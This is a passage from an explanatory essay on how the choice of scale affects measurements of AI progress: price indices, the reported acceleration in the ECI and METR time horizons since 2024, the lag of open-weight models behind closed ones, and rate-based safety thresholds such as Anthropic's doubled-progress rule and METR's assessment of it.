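Economists also need a scale of capability to measure how quickly AI is getting cheaper. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) examined list prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026. Tracking each model's own price gives a fall of 7 percent a year. This misses most of the change, because companies tend to introduce better models at similar prices instead of cutting the price of old ones. Zhu therefore estimated how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and used this to compare prices at constant capability. The main estimate was a fall of about 40 percent a year.

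The capability scale comes from an item response model fitted to 64 benchmarks, ten of which link older models to newer ones. Six of these ten behaved differently for models released in different years. One possible reason is that newer models had seen the questions in training (contamination). Zhu removed the six and refitted the scale. The models' capability ranking barely changed (the rank correlation between old and new estimates was 0.998), but the estimated fall in prices changed a lot. The table gives the yearly fall for three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates.

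| Treatment of errors in capability | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 59% | 32% |
| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| Repeat the analysis with random plausible values (main method) | 40% | 29% |

In the first row, the average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with either set of benchmarks. But a model one standard deviation more capable was estimated to cost about 2.7 times as much on the original scale and 1.6 times as much on the new one, so the same improvement was worth much less on the new scale. Stretching or shrinking the whole scale evenly would not have changed the index, so the difference comes from changes in the relative distances between models.

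Zhu measures the shift on a logarithmic scale, where it is 0.51 a year in the first row and 0.40 in the second. With the main method it is only 0.17, and its 95 percent interval includes zero. The test shows that two scales can rank models almost identically and still give very different rates of change. It can't prove that the six benchmarks were contaminated, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

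The broader finding is less sensitive. In all six cells of the table, the central estimate is a fall several times faster than the 7 percent fall in individual models' prices. But two of the six intervals are also consistent with no fall, so even this finding is less certain without the suspect benchmarks.

### How much distortion it would take

As with the ECI, an analyst can work out how uneven a scale would have to be to overturn a verdict. In Marcus's chart, the two yearly rates would be equal if each point between 85 and 87 percent counted six times as much as a point between 54 and 85. The factor is 1.6 in log-odds and 3.5 in odds, both well short of six. In the invented series, a factor of four would make the rates equal, and the factor in log-odds is 3.7, so that slowdown is much easier to reverse.

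Verdicts are most likely to change on another scale when they compare gains in the middle of a scale with gains near one end, as Constantin's did. All-or-nothing marking adds a problem at the bottom of the scale, because it gives zero both to an answer with one wrong token and to an answer with five. No formula applied to the published percentages can recover that difference, so Schaeffer and colleagues had to return to the models' answers.

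Other choices can matter as much as the scale. Adding one month, August 2026, changes the yearly fall in Zhu's main index from 40 to 52 percent. Zhu left that month out after seeing the result, because its prices came from a different source and most models sold in both July and August had kept the same price.

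## The reported acceleration since 2024 on different scales

One current dispute involves many of these problems. Epoch AI reported that the growth rate of the ECI frontier nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It found a similar change in METR's time horizons, which began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. Epoch AI had extended the index back to December 2021 to get a longer record, but it warns that the values before 2023 are very uncertain.

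The reported 40 percent acceleration is in the rate of doublings, not in hours gained, as if the horizon began doubling every five months instead of every seven. If a distorted scale accounted for all of this, a doubling after October 2024 would have to represent only 71 percent as much progress as an earlier one. The corresponding figure for the ECI is 54 percent, so its scale would have to be more distorted than the horizon's.

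### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the claim on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. The mathematics index combines results on individual questions from several sources, including FrontierMath, the hardest level of MATH, and mock papers for an American competition.

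Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series. The simplest was a straight line, and another was a pair of independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The others included a line with one bend, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

What such a curve implies depends on the scale. A straight line in log hours is already exponential growth in hours. An exponential fitted to the log horizon,

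ln *h* = *a* + *b* · e^(*ct*)

is therefore a double exponential in hours. If the horizon doubled twice in one year, four times in the next and eight times in the year after that, it would grow 4-fold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold.

Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they forecast. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series and measured how far the predictions for the next six months were from the actual values. Then it added one more observation and repeated the process. A flexible curve that closely fits the earlier data does well on this test only if it also predicts what comes next.

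The pair of lines predicted best on every measure except WeirdML, where a single straight line worked best. On the other measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study doesn't establish the current growth rate. The main result was the same when Epoch AI used only major numbered releases, and when it interpolated between record-setting models so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

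The table also includes the result from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which fitted a line with one bend to scores on the predecessor of the ECI and found that growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year.

| Measure and curve | When the trend changed | Later rate divided by earlier |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, one bend | April 2024 | 1.85 |
| Predecessor of the ECI, one bend | April 2024 | 1.95 |
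| Log time horizon, one bend | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| ECI, log time horizon and mathematics index, two lines | First reasoning models | About 2 to 3 |
| WeirdML index, one line | No change | 1 |

The ECI appears to bend about five months before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, but those models could still be the cause. A line with one bend can't represent a sudden jump, so the best fit to data with a jump has an earlier bend. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year before and after the bend, a 3-point jump in September would be enough to move the apparent bend to April.

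Accurate predictions show that an index keeps following the same curve, but not that a one-point gain still represents the same amount of progress. If a change in the benchmarks had stretched the upper part of the ECI, the stretched line would be just as easy to extrapolate.

### Benchmarks that changed along with the models

Critics of both measures suggest that models may have improved at a constant rate while the tests changed. From 2024 onwards, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where one would expect reasoning models to do best. On average, these benchmarks discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. As they replaced the older benchmarks for measuring frontier models, the ECI may have come to reflect mainly the skills in which the newest models were strongest.

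The ECI estimates a slope for each benchmark, so sharper discrimination doesn't bend the trend by itself. But the fit also discourages large slopes. When the critics removed this restriction, the new benchmarks discriminated about twice as sharply as the old ones. If the true ratio is 2, a fit that estimates 1.5 exaggerates progress on the new benchmarks by a third. Correcting for this would cut the ECI's acceleration from a factor of 1.85 to about 1.4. The calculation is rough, since it assumes that the trend depended on old benchmarks before the bend and on new ones after it. Unrestricted estimates are also less stable.

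A shift in the mix of skills, like the one from vision to programming described earlier, could explain the rest. But if every skill improved at a constant rate, the index's growth rate would be a weighted average of those rates. It could reach 15 points a year only if at least one skill was already improving that fast before 2024, without the older benchmarks showing it.

The mathematics index also shows an acceleration. The critics reply that this index, too, combines older and newer benchmarks that differ in how sharply they discriminate between models. Of its main benchmarks, only MATH came out before 2024, and it discriminates 30 to 40 percent less sharply than the newer ones. The critics also think that the mathematics index accelerates less than the ECI, as they would expect if their explanation were right, but they admit that they may be seeing what they want to see.

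METR's tasks also come mainly from two different sets. Roughly the easiest quarter are very short software actions from a set called SWAA, and most of the rest are longer tasks from a set called HCAST. The frontier score on the whole collection began to rise faster at about the time it passed 25 percent. One reason to expect this is that a longer task resembles a chain of short actions. If a model's success rate on single actions rises from 90 to 95 percent, its log-odds rise by 0.75. On a chain of ten such actions, the success rate rises from 35 to 60 percent, and the log-odds rise by 1.02. METR's curve uses a single slope for all the tasks a model attempts, so it can't account for this difference.

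METR's fitted curve predicts more success on short tasks than models achieve, which is consistent with this account. A difference in discrimination would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would be shorter if it had passed all the short tasks it failed.

If the critics are right, the ECI and the time horizon don't corroborate each other, because both switched to tests that suit reasoning models at about the time those models appeared. WeirdML, as a single benchmark, would then show how progress looks without such a shift. Epoch AI instead explains the WeirdML result by the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and which developers haven't focused on in recent training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real acceleration.

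The critics call their evidence far from conclusive. The new benchmarks may discriminate more sharply only because their tasks are closer together in difficulty, which the ECI can handle. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also offers some evidence against the idea. Without the SWAA tasks, horizons grew from 2023 to 2025 at a rate within 11 percent of the rate for 2019 to 2025. If the short tasks had been slowing the measured trend by much, excluding them should have changed the result more. However, the paper came out in March 2025, when few reasoning models were available to test.

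Both sides also agree that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much as programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on those two fields, where computers can check answers automatically. Someone who mainly cares about those fields might not mind if the ECI has tilted towards them. But to say that progress in them sped up, that person would need an index that gave those fields the same weight before 2024 as after.

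### False alarms

A bend can also appear by chance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how easily this happens by fitting its usual scale to artificial scores and looking for a bend. It counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope was larger than the earlier one by a set factor. With moderate noise, this method detected a real doubling of speed within two to three months. Noise affected detection much more than the size of the acceleration did. Detection took about four times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest, but an eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a twofold one.

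The method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that had none. This rate varied from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. If someone initially thinks an acceleration is as likely as not, a detection with a 38 percent false-positive rate should raise their confidence only to 72 percent, even if the method never misses a real acceleration. The ratio in the real data was 1.95, just below the twofold threshold for detecting an acceleration.

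The researchers varied the size of the acceleration, the noise and the share of models that accelerated, but their simulated benchmarks became harder at a steady rate, so the simulations don't test the critics' explanation, which concerns a change in the benchmarks. A bend produced by a few lucky results should fade as new models arrive, but in the data from September 2026 the ECI frontier had still gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation by now, though a lasting change in the benchmarks could still explain the bend.

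### New tasks and new estimates

When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, it compared the growth of time horizons on the old and new sets. The table converts METR's doubling times into doublings per year.

| Period | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

(METR did not retest any model from before 2023, so the top right figure uses the original estimates for those models.) On both sets, horizons grew about 1.5 times as fast since 2024 as since 2023. Because the period since 2023 includes the period since 2024, the change in speed must have been larger than this.

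The speed depended considerably on the tasks. On the original set, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a difference of 4.7 doublings. On the expanded set, their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, a difference of 5.9 doublings, so METR's changes to the tasks widened the gap by about a quarter. All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, so the join with the short tasks remained. The similar acceleration on both sets is therefore no evidence against the critics.

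The timing of the change is also uncertain. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Those figures suggest most of the speed-up came in 2025. A few months and several models later, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2024 was 109 days on the original tasks, shorter than either yearly figure. In January 2026, Cotra still thought it was unclear whether the recent pace was really faster than the long-run trend.

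Errors in the human times probably did not cause the bend. Allowing for them in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14 percent but hardly changed the doubling times. The reanalysis did not, however, check how sharply the tasks discriminate between AI models.

Nguyen and Fithian did not test for a change in speed, but their re-estimated abilities match METR's log horizons with an *R*² of 0.996, so a large bend in one series should also appear in the other. A small bend might not, because a straight series and one whose slope rises by 29 percent halfway along would match just as well. A 40 percent acceleration in the horizons could correspond to an acceleration of only 8 percent in the abilities, and a doubling of speed to one of about 50 percent. These figures assume evenly spaced points with the bend in the middle. So a bend as large as the two-line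 fit suggests would probably also appear in the abilities, but the smaller one might not. Nguyen and Fithian also gave all tasks the same discrimination, so a distortion at the join could affect the re-estimated abilities as well.

The acceleration might look smaller in corrected minutes. The correction makes horizons rise faster between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for AI. The frontier passed through much of that range before October 2024, so the correction would tend to steepen the earlier part of the trend.

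By February 2026, the expanded tasks were "nearly saturated", according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), which made recent growth hard to measure. The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues help with this. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to 3.3 doublings a year, which is between the rates since 2023 and since 2024 on the previous set. Rapid growth has therefore continued on much longer tasks. This can't settle what happened in 2024, though, because models from before then would fail almost all of the new long tasks. (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, but that would be a second acceleration.)

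METR's update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Epoch AI's suspicion that the acceleration is concentrated where computers can check the answers. But these results only measure how good models are now, so their judgement could also have improved faster since 2024 from a lower starting point.

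### Tests that would tell the explanations apart

The most direct check would be to run old and new models on one fixed set of questions, ranging from very easy to very hard, so that the trend wouldn't depend on a change of tests. Researchers would have to estimate ability from the results on individual questions, because an uneven mix of difficulties can by itself bend a curve of percentage scores. They would also need enough questions of each kind to analyse reasoning separately from other skills. At least one skill's trend should bend in 2024 if the models really started improving faster, while every trend should be straight if the reported acceleration came from the change of tests.

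Many older models are hard to test again. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the expanded tasks, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the software that lets models use tools. Models with downloadable weights could fill some of the gaps, but few of them were at the frontier.

Researchers could also refit METR's existing data with separate slopes for short and long tasks to see whether the bend disappears. For the ECI, they could hold the share of reasoning benchmarks constant over time, or use only benchmarks released before 2024. The drawback of the last option is that the newest models are close to the ceiling on most of the old benchmarks.

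The explanations also imply different trends for developers behind the frontier. If the join in METR's tasks causes the bend, each developer's trend should bend when its models' scores pass about 25 percent, whether or not they are reasoning models. If reasoning causes it, the trend should bend when the developer releases its first reasoning model, whatever the score at the time. The most informative developers would be those that passed 25 percent long before or long after that release.

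## Time gaps, and rules triggered by a doubled rate of progress

Analysts can avoid arguments about scales by measuring the gap between AI models in months. For example, to find how far an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) is behind closed models (available only through their developers' services), an analyst can look up when a closed model first reached the same score.

Let *F*(*u*) be the best closed score at date *u*, and suppose an open-weight model has a score of *s* at date *t*. Then

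gap = *t* − (the earliest date *u* at which *F*(*u*) ≥ *s*)

Applying an increasing transformation *g* to the scores doesn't change the time gap, because *F*(*u*) ≥ *s* and *g*(*F*(*u*)) ≥ *g*(*s*) are true on the same dates. In the running example, a follower that scores 80 percent in year 5 is two years behind, because the frontier reached 80 percent in year 3. The frontier's lead in year 5 is 15 percentage points, 1.56 in log-odds, or two halvings of the error rate, but the gap is two years on all three scales.

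### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026) applied this method to an index from Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. Gaps at release are therefore smaller than gaps on a typical day, so a fair comparison has to use the same kind throughout.

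Other measures give different gaps. On the ECI, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months using METR's time horizons. The gap seems to be longer for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates it at 6-7 months by comparing the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

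Even a single evaluator can find two different time gaps for one model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer simulated attacks against computer networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks, but only one from nearly seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. AISI considers the simulated-attack result weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

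The gap also depends on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. This could be because developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests, although the private benchmarks may also measure different skills.

AISI values the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Months are a natural unit for measuring that time. But Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the figures measure the time between public releases. If closed developers waited longer to release their models, the gap would shrink even if the underlying technology stayed the same.

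### What a time gap leaves out

The choice of scale can still affect a time gap if the calculation interpolates between scores. Suppose the follower in the example scores 85 percent in year 5. Raschka's method gives a gap of one year, because year 4 is the first year in which the frontier scored at least 85 percent. An analyst who draws a straight line between the frontier's scores for years 3 and 4 gets a gap of 1.5 years using percentages and 1.67 years using odds.

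Raschka's method avoids this problem but is sensitive to small errors in the scores. Raising a follower's score in year 5 from 80 to 81 percent cuts its measured gap from two years to one. On a smoother frontier, an error's effect depends on the speed of progress. At 14 ECI points a year, an error of three points shifts the gap by about two and a half months.

Rescaling a finished composite index doesn't change the time gap, but changing the weights of its benchmarks, or transforming their scores before averaging them, can change which models match and therefore change the gap.

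A time gap also doesn't show whether the frontier is accelerating. If open-weight developers reproduce every advance after exactly four months, the gap will stay at four months whether the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year or 28. The gap in points will be 4.7 at the slower rate and 9.3 at the faster one. A shrinking gap is ambiguous too, since the followers may have sped up or the leaders may have slowed down.

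Converting a gap in months into a difference in ability requires an estimate of how fast the frontier is moving. Mozilla converts its 4.4-month gap into closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long, which is right if their horizon doubles every 5.5 months. With the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's November update, the same gap would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

### Safety rules that refer to a rate

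Some safety rules depend on the speed of progress, so applying them requires choosing a scale. The main AI companies have rules for when AI starts to accelerate AI research, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reprints their wording. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, sets two conditions. The company must observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with what it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research rather than, for example, more staff or computing power.

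OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 refers to a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's rule refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number.

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of baseline progress in one year. This is a time gap, because at the end of that year the frontier would be one year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If we could observe the frontier that would have existed without AI's help, we could check the rule on any scale and get the same answer. Since we can't, we have to extend an earlier trend, and the result depends on which scale we use to extend it.

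Anthropic's own example uses a logarithmic scale, which treats equal ratios as equal progress. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally multiply "effective" computing power by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by about 81. On a linear scale, which treats equal amounts as equal progress, a normal year starting from 1 unit would add 8 units, and a year that went from 1 to 81 would add 80, which is ten times the normal rate.

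### A doubled rate on one scale but not another

Suppose five ECI points always correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did when Epoch AI launched the index. If the ECI rises by a constant 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year.

| Year | Index | Gain in points | Horizon | Gain in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | | 1 hour | |
| 1 | 165 | 15 | 8 hours | 7 |
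| 2 | 180 | 15 | 64 hours | 56 |
| 3 | 195 | 15 | 512 hours | 448 |

The rate never doubles on the index, so a company that applied Anthropic's rule to the index would never trigger it. In hours, the yearly gain grows eightfold every year. If the first year is the baseline, two years of baseline progress are 14 hours, and the horizon gains that much in the first six months of the second year. A company that applied the rule to hours would therefore trigger it almost immediately.

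Taking the logarithm of the horizon removes this conflict, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends doing so for any score that grows exponentially. But two reasonable scales can still differ on whether progress has sped up. If the number of index points per doubling of the horizon fell from five to four, a steady 15 points a year would mean 3 doublings a year at first and 3.75 later. Progress would then have sped up by a quarter in log hours but stayed constant on the index.

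Analysts often test for a change of speed with a slope ratio, the trend's slope after a chosen date divided by its slope before that date. The table shows this ratio for the running example, using year 3 as the dividing date and the average yearly gain on each side as the slope.

| Scale | Average gain, years 1 to 3 | Average gain, years 3 to 5 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 7.5 | 0.38 |
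| Log-odds | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Halvings of the error rate | 0.79 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Odds | 1.67 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

A rule triggered by a doubled rate would apply only in odds.

The baseline period matters as much as the scale. Epoch AI's two-segment fit gave a rate of 8.3 ECI points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 after it. A doubled rate is therefore 16.6 points a year if the baseline is the earlier period, and 31 if it is the later one. If the frontier gained 20 points in a year, that would count as a doubling only against the earlier baseline.

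### A threshold of five times the trend

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common rule that fits all three companies' wording. It measures a company's progress on the ECI and fits a trend to its past scores, with slope *r*₀. If *C*ₙ is the score of the company's latest record-setting model and *t*ₙ its release date, the recent rate is

*r*ₙ = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋₁) / (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁)

The company crosses the threshold if *r*ₙ is at least five times *r*₀ and at least three months separate the two models. If it releases models more often than that, the comparison uses an earlier model.

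The baseline could cover 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. The longer period gives a more precise slope, but a shallower one if progress had already sped up by 2024. Whichever period is used, the baseline has to stay fixed. If the rate grew by 50 percent every year and were always compared with the previous year's rate, the ratio would stay at 1.5, even though progress would be about five times as fast after four years.

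The proposal treats progress at five times the trend for three months as equivalent to Anthropic's doubled rate for a year. If the trend is 15 points a year, both put the frontier 15 points ahead of where it would have been. According to the table, that makes the horizon eight times as long as it would have been on trend. But the two rules aren't equivalent in plain hours. Starting from a one-hour horizon, the three months of faster progress add about 12 hours beyond the trend, while the doubled year adds 56.

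*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from a different set of benchmarks. The scores, read from Anthropic's chart, are 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, 152 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. The rise from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview took 134 days, a rate of about 44 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16 points a year, so the ratio is 2.66. The ratio would be 3.29 if the rise were measured from Opus 4.6, 61 days before Mythos Preview.

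Both ratios are below five but above two, and the same calculation gives 2.1 for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. These ratios don't establish that Anthropic met its condition, because each compares just two models over a few months and doesn't identify the cause. A single unusually large model can produce a high rate that doesn't last.

The measured speedup also depends on the index. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the gain was 7 points on Anthropic's index and 7.9 in Epoch AI's published scores. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it was 7 points on Anthropic's index and 5.4 on Epoch AI's. Given the time each step took, progress was 3.7 times as fast in the second step as in the first on Anthropic's index, and 2.6 times as fast on Epoch AI's. Errors of a point or two in the scores could account for much of this difference, which is another reason not to rely on pairs of models.

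*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges several limits. New benchmarks, better software for running the models, or more computing power per answer could change the trend. A company could delay a release to stay below the threshold. The rule also measures only past progress, so even the latest gains came before the latest model was available to help developers. It doesn't identify the cause of a speed-up, though faster progress might justify extra safety measures whatever the cause.

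Moderate distortion can't trigger a threshold of five. For steady progress to look five times as fast, a recent point would have to represent only a fifth as much progress as an earlier one, whereas half as much would be enough to trigger a threshold of two. But the higher threshold gives a later warning.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best-documented attempt to measure whether the rate of progress has doubled is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR had 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

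METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. These figures are good evidence of some acceleration on this index, but they aren't enough to tell whether the rate has doubled, because both ranges include values well below two.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier progress was slower. If the recent slope were the same in both analyses, the wider group's earlier slope would have to be about 36 percent steeper than Anthropic's. The same recent pace can therefore be nearly double one company's earlier pace but a much smaller increase over the industry's.

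METR also warned that Anthropic may have tuned its models to the benchmarks, and that the index may not reflect progress on less clearly defined work. If progress had really been steady, each index point gained since October 2025 would have to represent only 53 percent as much progress as an earlier point. At the bottom of the main interval, the figure would be 67 percent.

On the second condition in Anthropic's policy, METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Changing the scale can't help with this question, because even a perfect measure of speed wouldn't identify the cause.

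Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version of that report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the main indicators. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

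### Reporting a change of speed

AP (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. It would be more useful to say that scores on Anthropic's own index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and to give the interval. Without the scale, readers could take "twice as fast" to refer to hours of work, research output or the usefulness of the models.

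Analysts should also show the result on at least two scales that could plausibly give different verdicts. For a single benchmark, percentage points and log-odds are a good pair. For an index, the logarithm of the time horizon is a useful second measure, though METR's horizons are among the ECI's inputs. Using two nearly proportional scales, such as log-odds and probits in the middle of their range, adds little information. If the verdict depends on the scale, analysts should report both results and explain which scale suits the decision.

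Analysts should fix the baseline period, the dividing date and the rule for choosing models before the new results arrive. Otherwise they can try several combinations and report the one with the largest or smallest ratio. A safety rule should specify one main method in advance and use others as checks, as Epoch AI did with its alternative ways of preparing the data.

Finally, developers should publish results for individual questions, not just overall scores, so that other researchers can remove flawed questions, estimate how sharply each question discriminates between models, and recalculate a slope ratio on any scale. Outsiders can't do this for METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. But a table showing which questions each model got right needn't include the questions themselves. Anthropic could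 start with its older public models, whose results would probably reveal little to competitors but would let others check the baseline.
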